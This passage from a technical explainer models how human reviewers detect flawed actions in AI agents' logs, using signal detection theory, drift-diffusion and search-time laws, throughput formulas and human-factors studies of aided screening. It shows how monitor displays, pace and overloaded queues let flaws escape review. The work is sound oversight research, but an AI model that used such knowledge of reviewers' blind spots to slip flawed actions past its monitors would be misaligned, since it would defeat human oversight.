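Before showing anyone a highlight, a team can check for overlap by running the program on a log that people have already reviewed with the old display. It then compares the reviewers' hit rates on the flaws that the program would and would not have marked. If the errors are independent, the hit rate is 60% in both groups. Suppose instead that the reviewers had caught 54 of the 80 flaws that the program would mark and only 6 of the other 20, which is still 60% overall. If they then shift their criteria as before, and each group has the usual spread, they catch 9% of the flaws that the program misses, or about two out of 20. The pooled d' is still 2.54 instead of 2.60, provided that the errors on sound items remain independent. If those errors were correlated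 too, there would be more false alarms, because the program would highlight sound items that already looked odd to the reviewers.

### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley measured what people actually do with an aid, rather than what they could do, in three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 adults. The participants sorted samples of a fictional mineral, shown as images of random blue and orange dots in which an average of 52% had the dominant colour. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time (d' = 3), and the instructions stated this accuracy. In one experiment the aid only named a colour. In the other two it also gave the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14", and in one of those two the participants earned and lost points.

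The aid helped. In the first experiment, with orange as the signal, the average hit rate rose from 0.82 to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate fell from 0.14 to 0.10. Across all three, d' rose by 0.54 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.67). Bartlett and McCarley then compared each person's aided d' with what seven strategies would have produced:

| Strategy | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
|---|---|
| Weight both sources of evidence ideally | +1.00 |
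| Weight both sources equally | +0.92 |
| Shift the criterion ideally after a yes/no cue | +0.69 |
| Answer "signal" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to the better of the two | +0.29 |
| Side with the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by coin flip | −0.27 |

People fell a standard deviation short of the ideal. Most would have done better to copy the aid's answer every time, since with rates of 0.82 and 0.14 they were usually the weaker detector. The strength ratings did not detectably help. d' rose by 0.48 and 0.58 with the ratings and by 0.55 without them, so replacing a display's highlights with risk scores may not improve detection, although in theory it should.

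Bartlett and McCarley fitted the two-criterion model and found average criteria of −0.54 after a "yes" from the aid and 0.60 after a "no", about half the ideal values of −1.19 and 1.19. They could not quite establish that people shift their criteria in this way, because a model in which each person gives in to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements fitted equally well. That model fitted only if the shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across people, which they found implausible. A reviewer with a shifted criterion overrules the aid when the evidence is strong, while one who gives in at random is as likely to give in on a blatant case as on a doubtful one.

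If the reviewers made only half the ideal shifts, they would catch 72 flaws instead of 79, with 29 false alarms and a pooled d' of 2.43. But their hit rate on the flaws that the highlighter missed would be 44% instead of 29%. Underusing an aid wastes some of its information but also helps reviewers catch flaws it misses, and pooled d' reflects only the waste.

Later experiments had similar results. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied how the aid presented its advice and found that this made no difference to how much people depended on it. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people who compared faces with an aid's help again came closest to the least efficient strategies.

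The shortfall also grows with the quality of the aid. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did tasks of different difficulty with aids of different reliability, and they fell furthest below the ideal with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and only the two more reliable ones improved discrimination. The doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) explains that people come closest to the ideal with a poor aid because the best strategy with a useless aid is to ignore it. Closeness to the ideal is therefore a reason to choose a display only if the team's d' is also high.

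Most of these participants made simple laboratory judgements. In the dot experiments, half the items were signals and people learned after each one whether they had been right. Reviewers who rarely see a flaw or get feedback might rely on a highlighter much more than these participants did. The experiments give good reason not to assume ideal use of a highlighter, but a team still has to measure its own reviewers' two criteria.

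### Acting on a highlight and trusting its absence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, acting when the system gives a warning, from reliance, refraining from action when it gives none. In the log, compliance means flagging a highlighted item and reliance means passing an unhighlighted one. Each depends on its own criterion, so a reviewer can do a lot of one and little of the other.

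People's responses to warnings need not match how useful the warnings are. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer had students sort items in a simulated production plant with the help of a yes/no warning. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warning was, but they kept responding to useless warnings until the end of the experiment.

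Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, measured compliance and reliance in certified airport screeners and students who searched X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of each group worked with an aid that could frame a suspect bag or object, and the analysis included 15 people in each of the four resulting groups. Screeners rejected the bag after 76% of the aid's "target" messages (compliance) and passed it after 96% of its "no target" messages (reliance), compared with 58% and 88% for students.

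Chavaillaz and colleagues infer that experts judge an aid's reliability better, but these percentages also reflect what people would have done without any aid. Since the aid never missed a target, every bag with a "no target" message was harmless. The d' and c of the unaided groups imply that screeners passed about 94% of harmless bags anyway and students about 89%, close to the reported reliance rates of 96% and 88%. In the log, reviewers who never saw a highlight would likewise have a reliance rate of 94%. Under the best response the rate rises only to 99%, yet hits on the missed flaws fall by half. Compliance and reliance rates mean little without this unaided baseline, which the silent run of the program supplies.

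For the screeners, the aid worked like display B. Their d' was 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it, while c fell from 0.43 to 0.17, which corresponds to the hit rate rising from about 76% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from about 6% to 9%. (The paper's discussion describes the opposite shift, with fewer "target" responses when the aid was used, but its table of means shows c falling.) The students' sensitivity did improve, with d' rising from 1.15 to 1.49. The aid never missed a weapon, so the study could not show whether relying on it would lead either group to overlook weapons it failed to highlight.

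## How detection depends on inspection time

With display C, d' rose from 1.90 to 2.29, but the counts used to calculate it don't include how long the reviewers took. If they spent 40 seconds on each action with the old display and 80 with C, the extra time alone might explain the gain. People generally make fewer errors when they take more time, and they can choose how much to take. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and it makes d' hard to interpret unless the inspection time is also known.

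The formulas for d' and c describe the evidence a reviewer has when making a decision, but not when the reviewer makes it. *Towards an optimal decision strategy of visual search* (2014) makes the same point about most ideal-observer models built on signal detection theory. A reviewer needs time to reach a flaw and more time to judge it, and too little time for either causes misses.

### Giving up before reaching the flaw

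An action in an agent's log has many details, such as the command, the files it touched and the permissions it used. A reviewer checks them until one looks wrong or continuing no longer seems worthwhile. The quitting threshold is the point at which a reviewer stops without having found anything wrong.

*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) describes Chun and Wolfe's account of how people set this threshold. In this account, a person first ranks the objects in view at a glance by their resemblance to the target, then inspects them one at a time in that order and stops at the threshold. The person stops a little sooner on the next search after correctly reporting no target, and searches longer after a miss.

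That only works if people learn of their misses, and reviewers seldom do. Becker and colleagues suspected that people without feedback decide when to stop by how long it usually takes them to find something. Their participants searched 24 dim rings for one with a gap at the top. No ring had that gap at first. On trials with a target, the program swapped it in during an eye movement, close to where the eye would land, after two seconds in one block and four in the other. People therefore found targets sooner in the two-second block, although the images were alike. In that block they also gave up sooner when there was no target, by 0.65 seconds when half the trials had a target and by 1.08 seconds when 80% did. At 80%, they looked at 77% of the rings in the two-second block and 81% in the four-second block.

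A display that makes easy flaws quicker to find might therefore lead reviewers to spend less time on everything else, including the actions with subtle flaws. The experiment could not measure how spending less time affects the miss rate, because the target appeared wherever the person was looking. Becker and colleagues add that the effect may be small when other cues guide the search.

Conspicuous but irrelevant objects also make people quit searching early, which speeds up "absent" answers and increases misses. *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy* (Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues, 2023) reports that telling people to favour accuracy does not remove the effect. Clutter can have a similar effect. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* cites an experiment in which larger sets of distractors slowed people down less than expected, probably because they gave up before they found the target.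 People can therefore respond as quickly on a busier display as on the old one while missing more targets.

### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

Once a reviewer is looking at the right detail, judging it still takes time. The drift-diffusion model represents the judgement as a running total of noisy evidence that moves between two boundaries, one for "flawed" and one for "sound". The reviewer decides when the total reaches one of them. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct boundary, and it measures the quality of the evidence. The boundary separation, a, measures caution, because the reviewer collects more evidence before deciding when the boundaries are farther apart. The starting point measures bias, because a total that starts closer to "flawed" needs less evidence to get there.

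If the total starts halfway and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, the standard results are

share correct = 1/(1 + e^(−av))

mean decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(av/2)

The table applies the model to an invented judgement about a suspicious command:

| | H | F | d' | c | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.2, a = 10, start halfway | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.36 | 0 | 19 s |
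| Boundaries half as far apart | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 0 | 6 s |
| Start at 6.5 instead of 5, nearer "flawed" | 0.94 | 0.23 | 2.31 | −0.42 | 15 s if flawed, 21 s if sound |
| Drift rate doubled | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.19 | 0 | 12 s |

Moving the starting point has much the same effect as moving the criterion, since c changes and d' hardly does. Halving the boundary separation nearly halves d', even though the display and the quality of the evidence are unchanged. The criterion c stays at 0 as the separation shrinks, so c can't be used to detect that the reviewer has become hasty. A better display should raise the drift rate, which makes decisions both faster and more accurate. If decisions become faster but less accurate, or slower but more accurate, a change in caution might be the whole explanation.

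### The exponential detection law

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, has a simple formula for the first problem, that of reaching the flaw. Suppose that at every moment the reviewer has the same chance of finding a flaw that is there and still unfound. The unfound share then shrinks by the same fraction every second, which gives

P(found by t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

where κ is the mean time it takes to find a flaw. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on the time that AI assistance saves, credits the law to Koopman's work of 1946 and uses it to model how people check AI drafts.

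Take κ = 30 seconds and the log in which one action in ten is flawed:

| Inspection time per action | Share of flaws found | Actions per hour | Flaws found per hour | Flaws missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 39% | 240 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| 30 s | 63% | 120 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 60 s | 86% | 60 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 120 s | 98% | 30 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Cutting inspection from 60 seconds to 30 lowers the share of flaws found from 86% to 63%, but the reviewer gets through twice as many actions and so finds 46% more flaws per hour of inspection. If reviewers flag only some of the flaws they find, every hit rate shrinks by the same factor, so the increase is still 46%. A team that introduced a new display and a faster pace together could report the increase as a gain in throughput, even if the display had no effect.

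The 46% gain assumes that reviewers always have more actions to review. With a single log of 1,000 actions, the faster reviewers finish in 8.3 hours instead of 16.7, but they find only 63 of the 100 flaws instead of 86. If there are more actions than the team can review, skimming may be the right policy, but the team can do that with the old display and a timer.

The number of flaws found per hour also keeps rising as inspection gets shorter, up to a limit of 12 when reviewers barely glance at each action. In practice, reviewers need some time to open and understand each action, so the rate is no longer highest for the shortest inspections. With ten seconds of this overhead per action, the rate peaks at about 22 seconds of search, but reviewers still miss nearly half the flaws at that point.

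The best inspection time depends on how much extra time a missed flaw takes up. Another second of search is worthwhile as long as the chance that it reveals a flaw, multiplied by the seconds saved by catching that flaw now, exceeds 1. In Lijo's model, where the reviewer commits to a time in advance, the best inspection time is κ × ln(qL/κ), where q is the prevalence and L is the extra time that a missed flaw takes up compared with a caught one. For the log, 60 seconds is best if L is 37 minutes, and 30 seconds is best if L is about 14 minutes.

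By the same formula, reviewers who underestimate the prevalence stop too soon, so they appear faster but miss more flaws. Lijo tested this with an AI model that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Lijo notes that this is not direct evidence about people.

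The calculated criterion can change when reviewers skim, even if they judge what they see by the same standard. Suppose that sound details occasionally look wrong, so that reviewers flag 5% of sound actions in 60 seconds but only 2.5% in 30, because they see fewer details. The rates for 60 seconds give d' = 2.75 and c = 0.27, and those for 30 seconds give d' = 2.29 and c = 0.81. From the higher c, an analyst would conclude that the reviewers had begun to require stronger evidence before flagging an action, when they had only looked at fewer details.

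The law makes the strong assumption that the chance of finding a flaw stays constant, which rules out reviewers getting tired, starting with the likeliest places or keeping track of what they have already read. If a reviewer instead covered an action systematically at a steady pace, the share of flaws found would rise linearly with time until it reached 100%. The law also assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. If half of them had a κ of 10 seconds and the other half a κ of 50 seconds, reviewers would find 85% of flaws in 60 seconds and 70% in 30. Reviewers who spent 30 seconds on each action would therefore find 65% more flaws per hour, but they would miss 55% of the hard flaws and 5% of the easy ones, a difference that the total count would hide.

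### Telling early quitting from a stricter standard

Misses can increase because reviewers stop looking sooner or because they demand more evidence before they call a detail wrong. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, separated these two causes by changing how often a target was present. When targets became rarer, people demanded more evidence before reporting one and answered "absent" sooner. When targets became more common, both changes reversed. Their d' and the time they took to find a target did not vary with how often targets appeared. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that people set both a criterion for each object they look at and a quitting threshold for the whole search. A model with one overall criterion could not explain the results.

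Early quitting therefore shows up mainly in the time spent on sound items, because people stop searching anyway once they find something. Eye movements distinguish early quitting from a stricter standard more directly. People who quit early look at fewer objects and often never look at the target they miss, while people with a stricter standard look at the target and pass it anyway. Peltier and Becker (2016) found that misses in which people had looked at the target also increased as targets became rarer. At the same time, people looked longer at targets and more briefly at other objects. Signal detection theory does not cover viewing times, but the drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern if the starting point has moved away from "target".

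In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, finding targets quickly shortened looks at other objects from 345 to 331 milliseconds but left looks at targets about the same length. The researchers interpret this as one decision boundary moving closer, not as a shift in the starting point. They call their explanation of why this happened speculative, and the length of looks did not change in their first experiment.

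The same records can show where an improvement comes from. In *Visual skills in airport-security screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people search X-ray images of bags for knives over five sessions. Sensitivity rose with practice, entirely because people got better at recognising the knives they looked at. Their scanning did not become more effective. Haste, however, mainly affected scanning in a later baggage experiment cited by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. People told to favour speed looked at fewer places, and more briefly, so they failed to look at the target more often. They recognised the targets they did look at about as often as before.

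Eye tracking cannot perfectly separate misses where the reviewer never looked at the target from misses where they looked but did not recognize it. *Errors in visual search* notes that a glance two degrees to the side may be enough to identify a high-contrast letter but not a faint one, so using a fixed distance to define "looked at" misclassifies some misses. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, which cut each search off after 0.8 seconds, the distance between gaze and target distinguished hits from misses with an area under the curve of 0.70, well above chance but far from perfect. A team without an eye tracker can use its review software to record which panels of an action the reviewer opened and for how long. A reviewer who misses a flaw in a panel they never opened clearly quit early, but the record does not prove that they read the panels they did open.

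### Five or ten seconds per bag

Rieger and colleagues tested how time pressure, an automated aid and expectations about a target's location affect detection in luggage screening. They randomly gave novices either 5 or 10 seconds per X-ray image and analysed results from 45 people, who each judged 240 images. Half the images contained a gun or a knife. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds and then turned grey, and participants uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse. This let the program record how much of each bag they had searched. In one half of the experiment, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a threat, but not where. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the targets were in the same quarter of the image.

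| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Sensitivity d_a | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Criterion c | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Mean time for correct answers | 4.8 s | 3.2 s |
| Extra time on harmless bags | 3.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Share of image uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% |

Time pressure made people worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. They saved most of the time on harmless bags, as early quitting predicts. The reported averages imply a hit rate of about 95% with 10 seconds and 85% with 5. From these and the mean times, the hurried group found roughly a third more weapons per hour of inspection, so the skimming bonus appears in real data too. (The times leave out errors and searches that ran out of time, so this is only a rough figure.)

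The false alarms cast doubt on Rieger and colleagues' conclusion, based on the higher c, that people under time pressure demanded more evidence before reporting a target. People who demand more evidence should flag fewer harmless bags, but the averages imply that participants flagged about 13% with 10 seconds and 17% with 5. The value of c rose because d' fell and the midpoint between the curves moved towards the harmless bags, the reverse of what lowered c for display C. The instructions also counted a missing answer as "absent", which turned unfinished searches into misses. Early quitting and missing answers would both reduce false alarms, so the increase suggests that hurried participants also judged what they uncovered less well, or guessed more.

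The aid did not improve accuracy, which was 86.3% with it and 88.3% without. Sensitivity did not change significantly, and participants became more willing to flag bags, as expected with an aid whose errors were mostly false alarms. On its own, the aid had a d_a of 2.59, better than the hurried group and worse than the unhurried group. The hurried participants could therefore have done better by following it more closely, but they showed no sign of relying on it more. With the aid, participants also searched less of each harmless bag before passing it.

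Participants found targets in the usual quarter of the image sooner than targets elsewhere (after 2.7 seconds on average instead of 3.0) and after uncovering less of the image (26% instead of 30%). Time pressure did not significantly change either effect. With 5 seconds to search, participants were also 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the target was in its usual quarter, but with 10 seconds its location made no difference to accuracy. If log reviewers behave similarly, working faster will reduce their accuracy most for flaws in unexpected places, and a test that uses only familiar flaws will underestimate the loss of accuracy.

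### Comparing curves instead of points

Airports are replacing flat X-ray images with three-dimensional scans that screeners can rotate and enlarge. *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search* reports two experiments, with 695 participants in total, that simulated this kind of display. People who used it answered more accurately than people who saw two fixed views, but they took longer. That result alone does not show which display is better, because the people who saw the fixed views might have been just as accurate with the extra time.

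To tell whether one display is better than another or reviewers are only working at a different pace, a team has to measure accuracy with each display at several inspection times and plot it against time. If the points for both displays lie on one curve, only the pace has changed. A better display raises the curve, so reviewers detect more in the same time or the same amount in less time. *Towards an optimal decision strategy of visual search* models the error rate at each response time as a function of target distinctness and image complexity, and a display can change both.

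The curves can also cross. Suppose a new display takes ten seconds to set up for each action but then lowers κ from 30 seconds to 20:

| Inspection time, including set-up | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 49% | 39% |
| 30 s | 63% | 63% |
| 60 s | 86% | 92% |

A test at 30 seconds would find no difference, and a team that can spare only 20 seconds per action should keep the old display. A team that insists on finding 86% of flaws needs 50 seconds with the new display instead of 60. It can review 72 actions per hour instead of 60, and if the false-alarm rate has not risen, this is a real gain in effective throughput. (Any change in follow-up time comes on top.)

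Time limits like those Rieger and colleagues used are one way to collect such curves. A team could randomly assign limits of 20, 30, 60 and 90 seconds, for example, within each display and record the actual times, because reviewers may finish early. It should count hits and false alarms separately at each limit, since time pressure may also change how readily people flag items. Plotting d_a, or the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, against time helps avoid mistaking such a change for an improvement in the display. A composite score can replace the plot with a single number, but only by fixing in advance how much accuracy to trade for each second saved. Comparing the slow and fast decisions of reviewers who set their own pace doesn't give the same curve, because people spend longer on hard items. Their slow decisions can therefore be less accurate, even if every reviewer would do better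 with more time.

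## Counting detections per reviewer hour

Inspection ends when the reviewer flags an action or passes it, but each flag needs follow-up. Someone has to open the files the agent changed, check the agent's permissions and decide whether anything went wrong. False alarms take up this time just as real flaws do, so a display that produces more flags can slow a team down even if each inspection takes the same time as before.

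### A rate that includes follow-up

Let p be the prevalence, t the inspection time per action and g the follow-up time per flag, both in seconds. The chance that an action is flawed and the reviewer flags it is pH, and the chance that it is sound and the reviewer flags it anyway is (1 − p)F. An average action therefore takes t seconds of inspection plus g × [pH + (1 − p)F] seconds of follow-up, and it yields pH detections. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so

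detections per reviewer hour = 3600·p·H / (t + g·[pH + (1 − p)F])

Suppose inspecting an action takes 60 seconds with every display, and following up on a flag takes five minutes. With the old display, reviewers raise 0.06 correct flags and 0.045 false alarms per action. These 0.105 flags add an average of 31.5 seconds of follow-up, bringing the total to 91.5 seconds per action. Reviewers therefore make 0.06 × 3,600/91.5 = 2.36 detections an hour.

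| Follow-up time per flag | Old display | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 minutes (g = 300) | 2.36 | 2.41 | 2.78 |
| 10 minutes (g = 600) | 1.76 | 1.65 | 2.03 |

Without follow-up, B and C look equally good. With five minutes of follow-up per flag, B is only slightly better than the old display, and with ten minutes it is worse. B and the old display perform equally when follow-up takes 354 seconds, or 5.9 times as long as inspection.

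Leaving out follow-up time also rewards pointless flagging. A reviewer who spent 60 seconds on each action and flagged every one would score 6.0 detections an hour in the first row, more than with any of the displays. With five minutes of follow-up per flag included, the same reviewer would score 1.0.

Using one value of g for all flags is a simplification. A false alarm may be quick to dismiss, or it may take longer than a real flaw because the reviewer finds nothing that would end the investigation. If real flaws take ten minutes and false alarms two, the old display yields 2.13 detections an hour and B yields 2.30. With those times swapped, the old display yields 2.29 and B yields 2.12. A trial should therefore time the two kinds of flag separately.

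It should also divide total detections by total hours instead of averaging the reviewers' individual rates. If one reviewer finds ten flaws in one hour and another finds ten in five hours, their rates average 6.0 an hour, but together they find 20 flaws in six hours, or 3.3 an hour. Lijo makes the same point about speedups from AI tools. He constructs a case in which a tool lengthens the typical task by 10.5% but cuts total hours by 10.4%, because it saves time on the long tasks. He recommends the ratio of total times, since that is what a manager means by hours saved.

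### Fixed hours and fixed queues

Detections per hour is the right measure for a team with more actions than it can review. A team with a fixed queue, such as one log a week, needs to know how many flaws it will miss and how long the log will take:

| Per 1,000 actions | Old display | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws missed | 40 | 26 | 26 |
| Hours, 5 minutes per flag | 25.4 | 30.8 | 26.6 |
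| Hours, 10 minutes per flag | 34.2 | 44.8 | 36.5 |

At ten minutes per flag, B has the lowest hourly rate, but whether it is better than the old display depends on how many hours the team has. With 45 hours per log, the team can finish with either display, and it catches 74 flaws with B and 60 with the old one. With 35 hours, it can still finish with the old display, but with B it gets through only 78% of the log and catches 58. The team catches more flaws with B if it has more than about 36 hours per log.

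With B and 35 hours, 42 flaws get through, about 20 in actions that the reviewers passed and 22 in actions that nobody opened. The team's count of flaws caught includes neither group. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes this problem for institutions such as patent offices, where review works only if the number of submissions times the review time each needs stays within the available reviewer time. Beyond that limit, reviewers skip some submissions or read them less carefully, and undetected errors rise with volume while the institution sees only the errors it catches.

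Naito divides the time spent on each item into working out what kind of statement a text makes, judging it, and responding to the judgment, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. He expects more accurate AI to tend to reduce judging time but not response time, which grows with the number of outputs that need a response. His model is theoretical, and he has not measured these times. If he is right, a display that speeds up only the judging will affect a shrinking share of the workload.

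### Effective throughput

A claim that reviewers can "monitor more" usually refers to items per hour, which doesn't measure accuracy. Effective throughput is the number of items reviewed per hour with the hit rate and the false-alarm rate held at stated levels. A display raises effective throughput if reviewers can review more items per hour without the hit rate falling below its stated level or the false-alarm rate rising above its own.

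Comparing items per hour without fixing the rates can make a better display look worse. If each flag takes five minutes to investigate, reviewers get through 39.3 actions an hour with the old display and 37.6 with display C. They are slower with C only because they find and investigate 14 more flaws per thousand actions.

This comparison uses the old display's rates, H = 0.60 and F = 0.05, as the stated levels. Any display used at those levels produces 105 flags per thousand actions, so unless the display changes how long each flag takes to investigate, only inspection time differs. With C, reviewers reach a hit rate of 0.74 in 60 seconds at the same false-alarm rate, so they can work faster and still reach 0.60. If detection follows the exponential law with a mean search time of 30 seconds, they need only 36 seconds per action to do so. At five minutes per flag, they review 53 actions an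 hour instead of 39, provided that F stays at 0.05. C therefore raises effective throughput by about a third.

The team could instead keep the 60 seconds and set the stated hit rate at 0.74. C reaches that rate at 37.6 actions an hour. Under the same exponential law, the old display never reaches it, because its hit rate levels off at 0.69 however long the reviewers search.

B fails this test if the evidence from flawed and sound items has the same spread. In that case, when its reviewers raise their threshold until F is back at 0.05, they catch 60 flaws in 60 seconds, the same as with the old display. If the slope is 0.6, they catch about 66, which would be a small but real gain.

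A display can also raise effective throughput without improving detection. If a new display put the relevant files next to each flag and cut follow-up from 300 seconds to 200, reviewers whose hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same would get through 44 actions an hour instead of 39. A trial that timed reviewers only until they flagged an action would not measure this gain.

### When a lower threshold is worth having

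B's main effect was to make reviewers flag more readily, and some teams should want that. *Combining the unequal variance signal detection model with the health belief model* (2025) gives the same rule for the best threshold as Landy, but with separate benefits and costs for the four outcomes:

β_opt = [(1 − p)/p] × (benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)

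For equal spreads, *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the matching criterion as c_opt = ln β_opt / d'. Because of the logarithm, the effects of prevalence and of the values assigned to outcomes add together. With the old display, a prevalence of 10% alone puts the best criterion at ln(9)/1.898 = 1.16. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and correct decisions carry no extra benefit, the criterion falls by ln(5)/1.898 = 0.85, to 0.31, which is about where B's reviewers were.

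Choosing between two displays as people actually use them requires less theory. B brings 14 more hits and 50 more false alarms than the old display, so it is better if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > 50/14 ≈ 3.6

This comparison uses only the counts, so it holds whatever the spreads are. The harm of a miss here means how much worse it is to miss a flaw than to catch it. On these counts, comparing C with the old display doesn't require weighing misses against false alarms, because C produces more hits without more false alarms.

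Passing the break-even does not justify buying B, because reviewers using the old display might do even better if told to flag more readily. If a miss is 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm per log, measured in false alarms, is 188 for both displays. Reviewers using the old display at the best threshold for that ratio would catch 68 flaws with 68 false alarms, for a total of 183. If a miss is ten times as bad, the totals are 445 for the old display as it was used, 355 for B and 325 for the old display at its best threshold. The best-threshold totals assume equal spreads. With a slope of 0.6, the instruction would not fully replace B.

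People may not adopt the threshold that the formula recommends. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (2026) models human decision-makers who distort both probabilities and payoffs before weighing them. A team that tells its reviewers that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm still has to check what threshold they actually use.

Lijo distinguishes two views of time saved. The "stopwatch view" includes only the time on the clock, while the "ledger view" also includes the errors that get through. In his example, two analysts receive the same AI draft of a brief. One takes 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst does better on the stopwatch view, but someone else will have to spend time dealing with the two errors.

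To compare such cases, Lijo divides the difference in time per task by the difference in errors that get through, and calls the result the break-even defect cost. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if each defect causes less than 600 minutes of loss later on. For a display that takes longer but lets fewer flaws through, the condition is reversed. At five minutes per flag, B takes 19.2 seconds more per action than the old display and lets through 0.014 fewer flaws, so it is worthwhile if a missed flaw causes a loss of more than 1,371 seconds, about 23 minutes. C is worthwhile if the loss is more than five minutes, the time needed to investigate a flaw. B's threshold is 4.6 times the follow-up time; it would be 3.6 times without the five minutes spent investigating each additional flaw caught. Neither threshold includes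 the workload that extra flags place on reviewers, which may be a separate burden.

The best threshold also depends on what the team wants to maximize. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (2024) derives different criteria for maximizing accuracy, reward, and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F). With the old display, maximizing H − F requires a β of 1, which gives 83 hits and 154 false alarms, while the threshold that maximizes accuracy gives only 42 hits.

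A team that wants the most detections per hour can find its threshold by setting the derivative of the throughput formula to zero, which gives

β = [(1 − p)/p] × w/(1 − w)

where w is the share of all reviewer time, at that threshold, spent following up real flaws. At ten minutes per flag, reviewers using the old display spend 36 of every 123 seconds this way, so w is 0.293 and β is 3.7. That is already their β. Under equal spreads, then, no instruction to flag more or less readily can raise their 1.76 detections an hour, and B does worse because it moves them along practically the same curve and away from the best point. At five minutes per flag, the best β is 2.3. With the old display, that threshold gives 70 hits, 75 false alarms and 2.43 detections an hour, slightly more than B's 2.41.

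### Scores that merge speed and accuracy

Researchers who want one number for performance often use a composite score instead. Four are common:

- Inverse efficiency score (IES) = mean time of correct answers / share correct. Lower is better.
- Rate-correct score (RCS) = number of correct answers / total time spent answering. Higher is better.
- Linear integrated speed-accuracy score (LISAS) = mean time of correct answers + share wrong × (S_RT / S_PE), where S_RT and S_PE are the standard deviations of a person's times and errors across trials. Lower is better.
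- Balanced integration score (BIS) = z(share correct) − z(mean time of correct answers), where z here means standardizing across all people and conditions in the experiment. Higher is better.

Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*, notes that another researcher independently proposed RCS under the name "throughput score". A report of higher throughput may therefore refer to a higher RCS, which doesn't hold either error rate fixed.

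All four formulas use the share of correct answers, so they are unsuitable for rare flaws. With 60 seconds per action, IES is 65.6 seconds for the old display, 68.3 for B and 64.6 for C. A reviewer who passes every action after one second is right 90% of the time and gets an IES of 1.1 seconds.

The scores have another problem even when half the items are flawed. The next table applies them to the drift-diffusion example of a judgement about a suspicious command. In one row the reviewer becomes hasty, with boundaries half as far apart, and in another the evidence becomes twice as good:

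| | Share correct | Mean time | IES | RCS, per minute | LISAS | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 88% | 19.0 s | 21.6 s | 2.8 | 24.4 s | −1.1 |
| Hasty reviewer | 73% | 5.8 s | 7.9 s | 7.6 | 8.6 s | −0.1 |
| Better evidence | 98% | 12.0 s | 12.3 s | 4.9 | 13.1 s | 1.2 |

LISAS uses the standard deviations within each row, and BIS is standardized over the three rows. IES, RCS and LISAS rank the hasty reviewer above the one with better evidence, even though the hasty reviewer is wrong more than a quarter of the time. BIS ranks the reviewer with better evidence first, but still ranks the hasty reviewer above the starting point.

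In *Same same but different*, Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022) tested BIS and LISAS on much smaller changes in caution. They used the drift-diffusion model to simulate 1,000 experiments, each with 20 people and 1,000 trials per condition. The two conditions differed only in boundary separation, which made responses 23 milliseconds slower and about two percentage points more accurate in the more cautious condition. A score unaffected by caution should show a significant difference in about 5% of such experiments. LISAS did so in 85%, as often as response time alone, and BIS in 6.7%. With other settings and larger changes in caution, BIS did so in up to 11%. When the quality of the evidence differed instead, BIS detected the difference in 96% of experiments and LISAS in 99%, more often than speed or accuracy alone.

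BIS and LISAS look alike, but LISAS standardizes by the spread of single trials, while BIS standardizes by the spread of people's averages, which is the variation the significance test uses. When Liesefeld and Janczyk put the spread of averages into the LISAS formula, its rate of false findings also fell to 6.7%.

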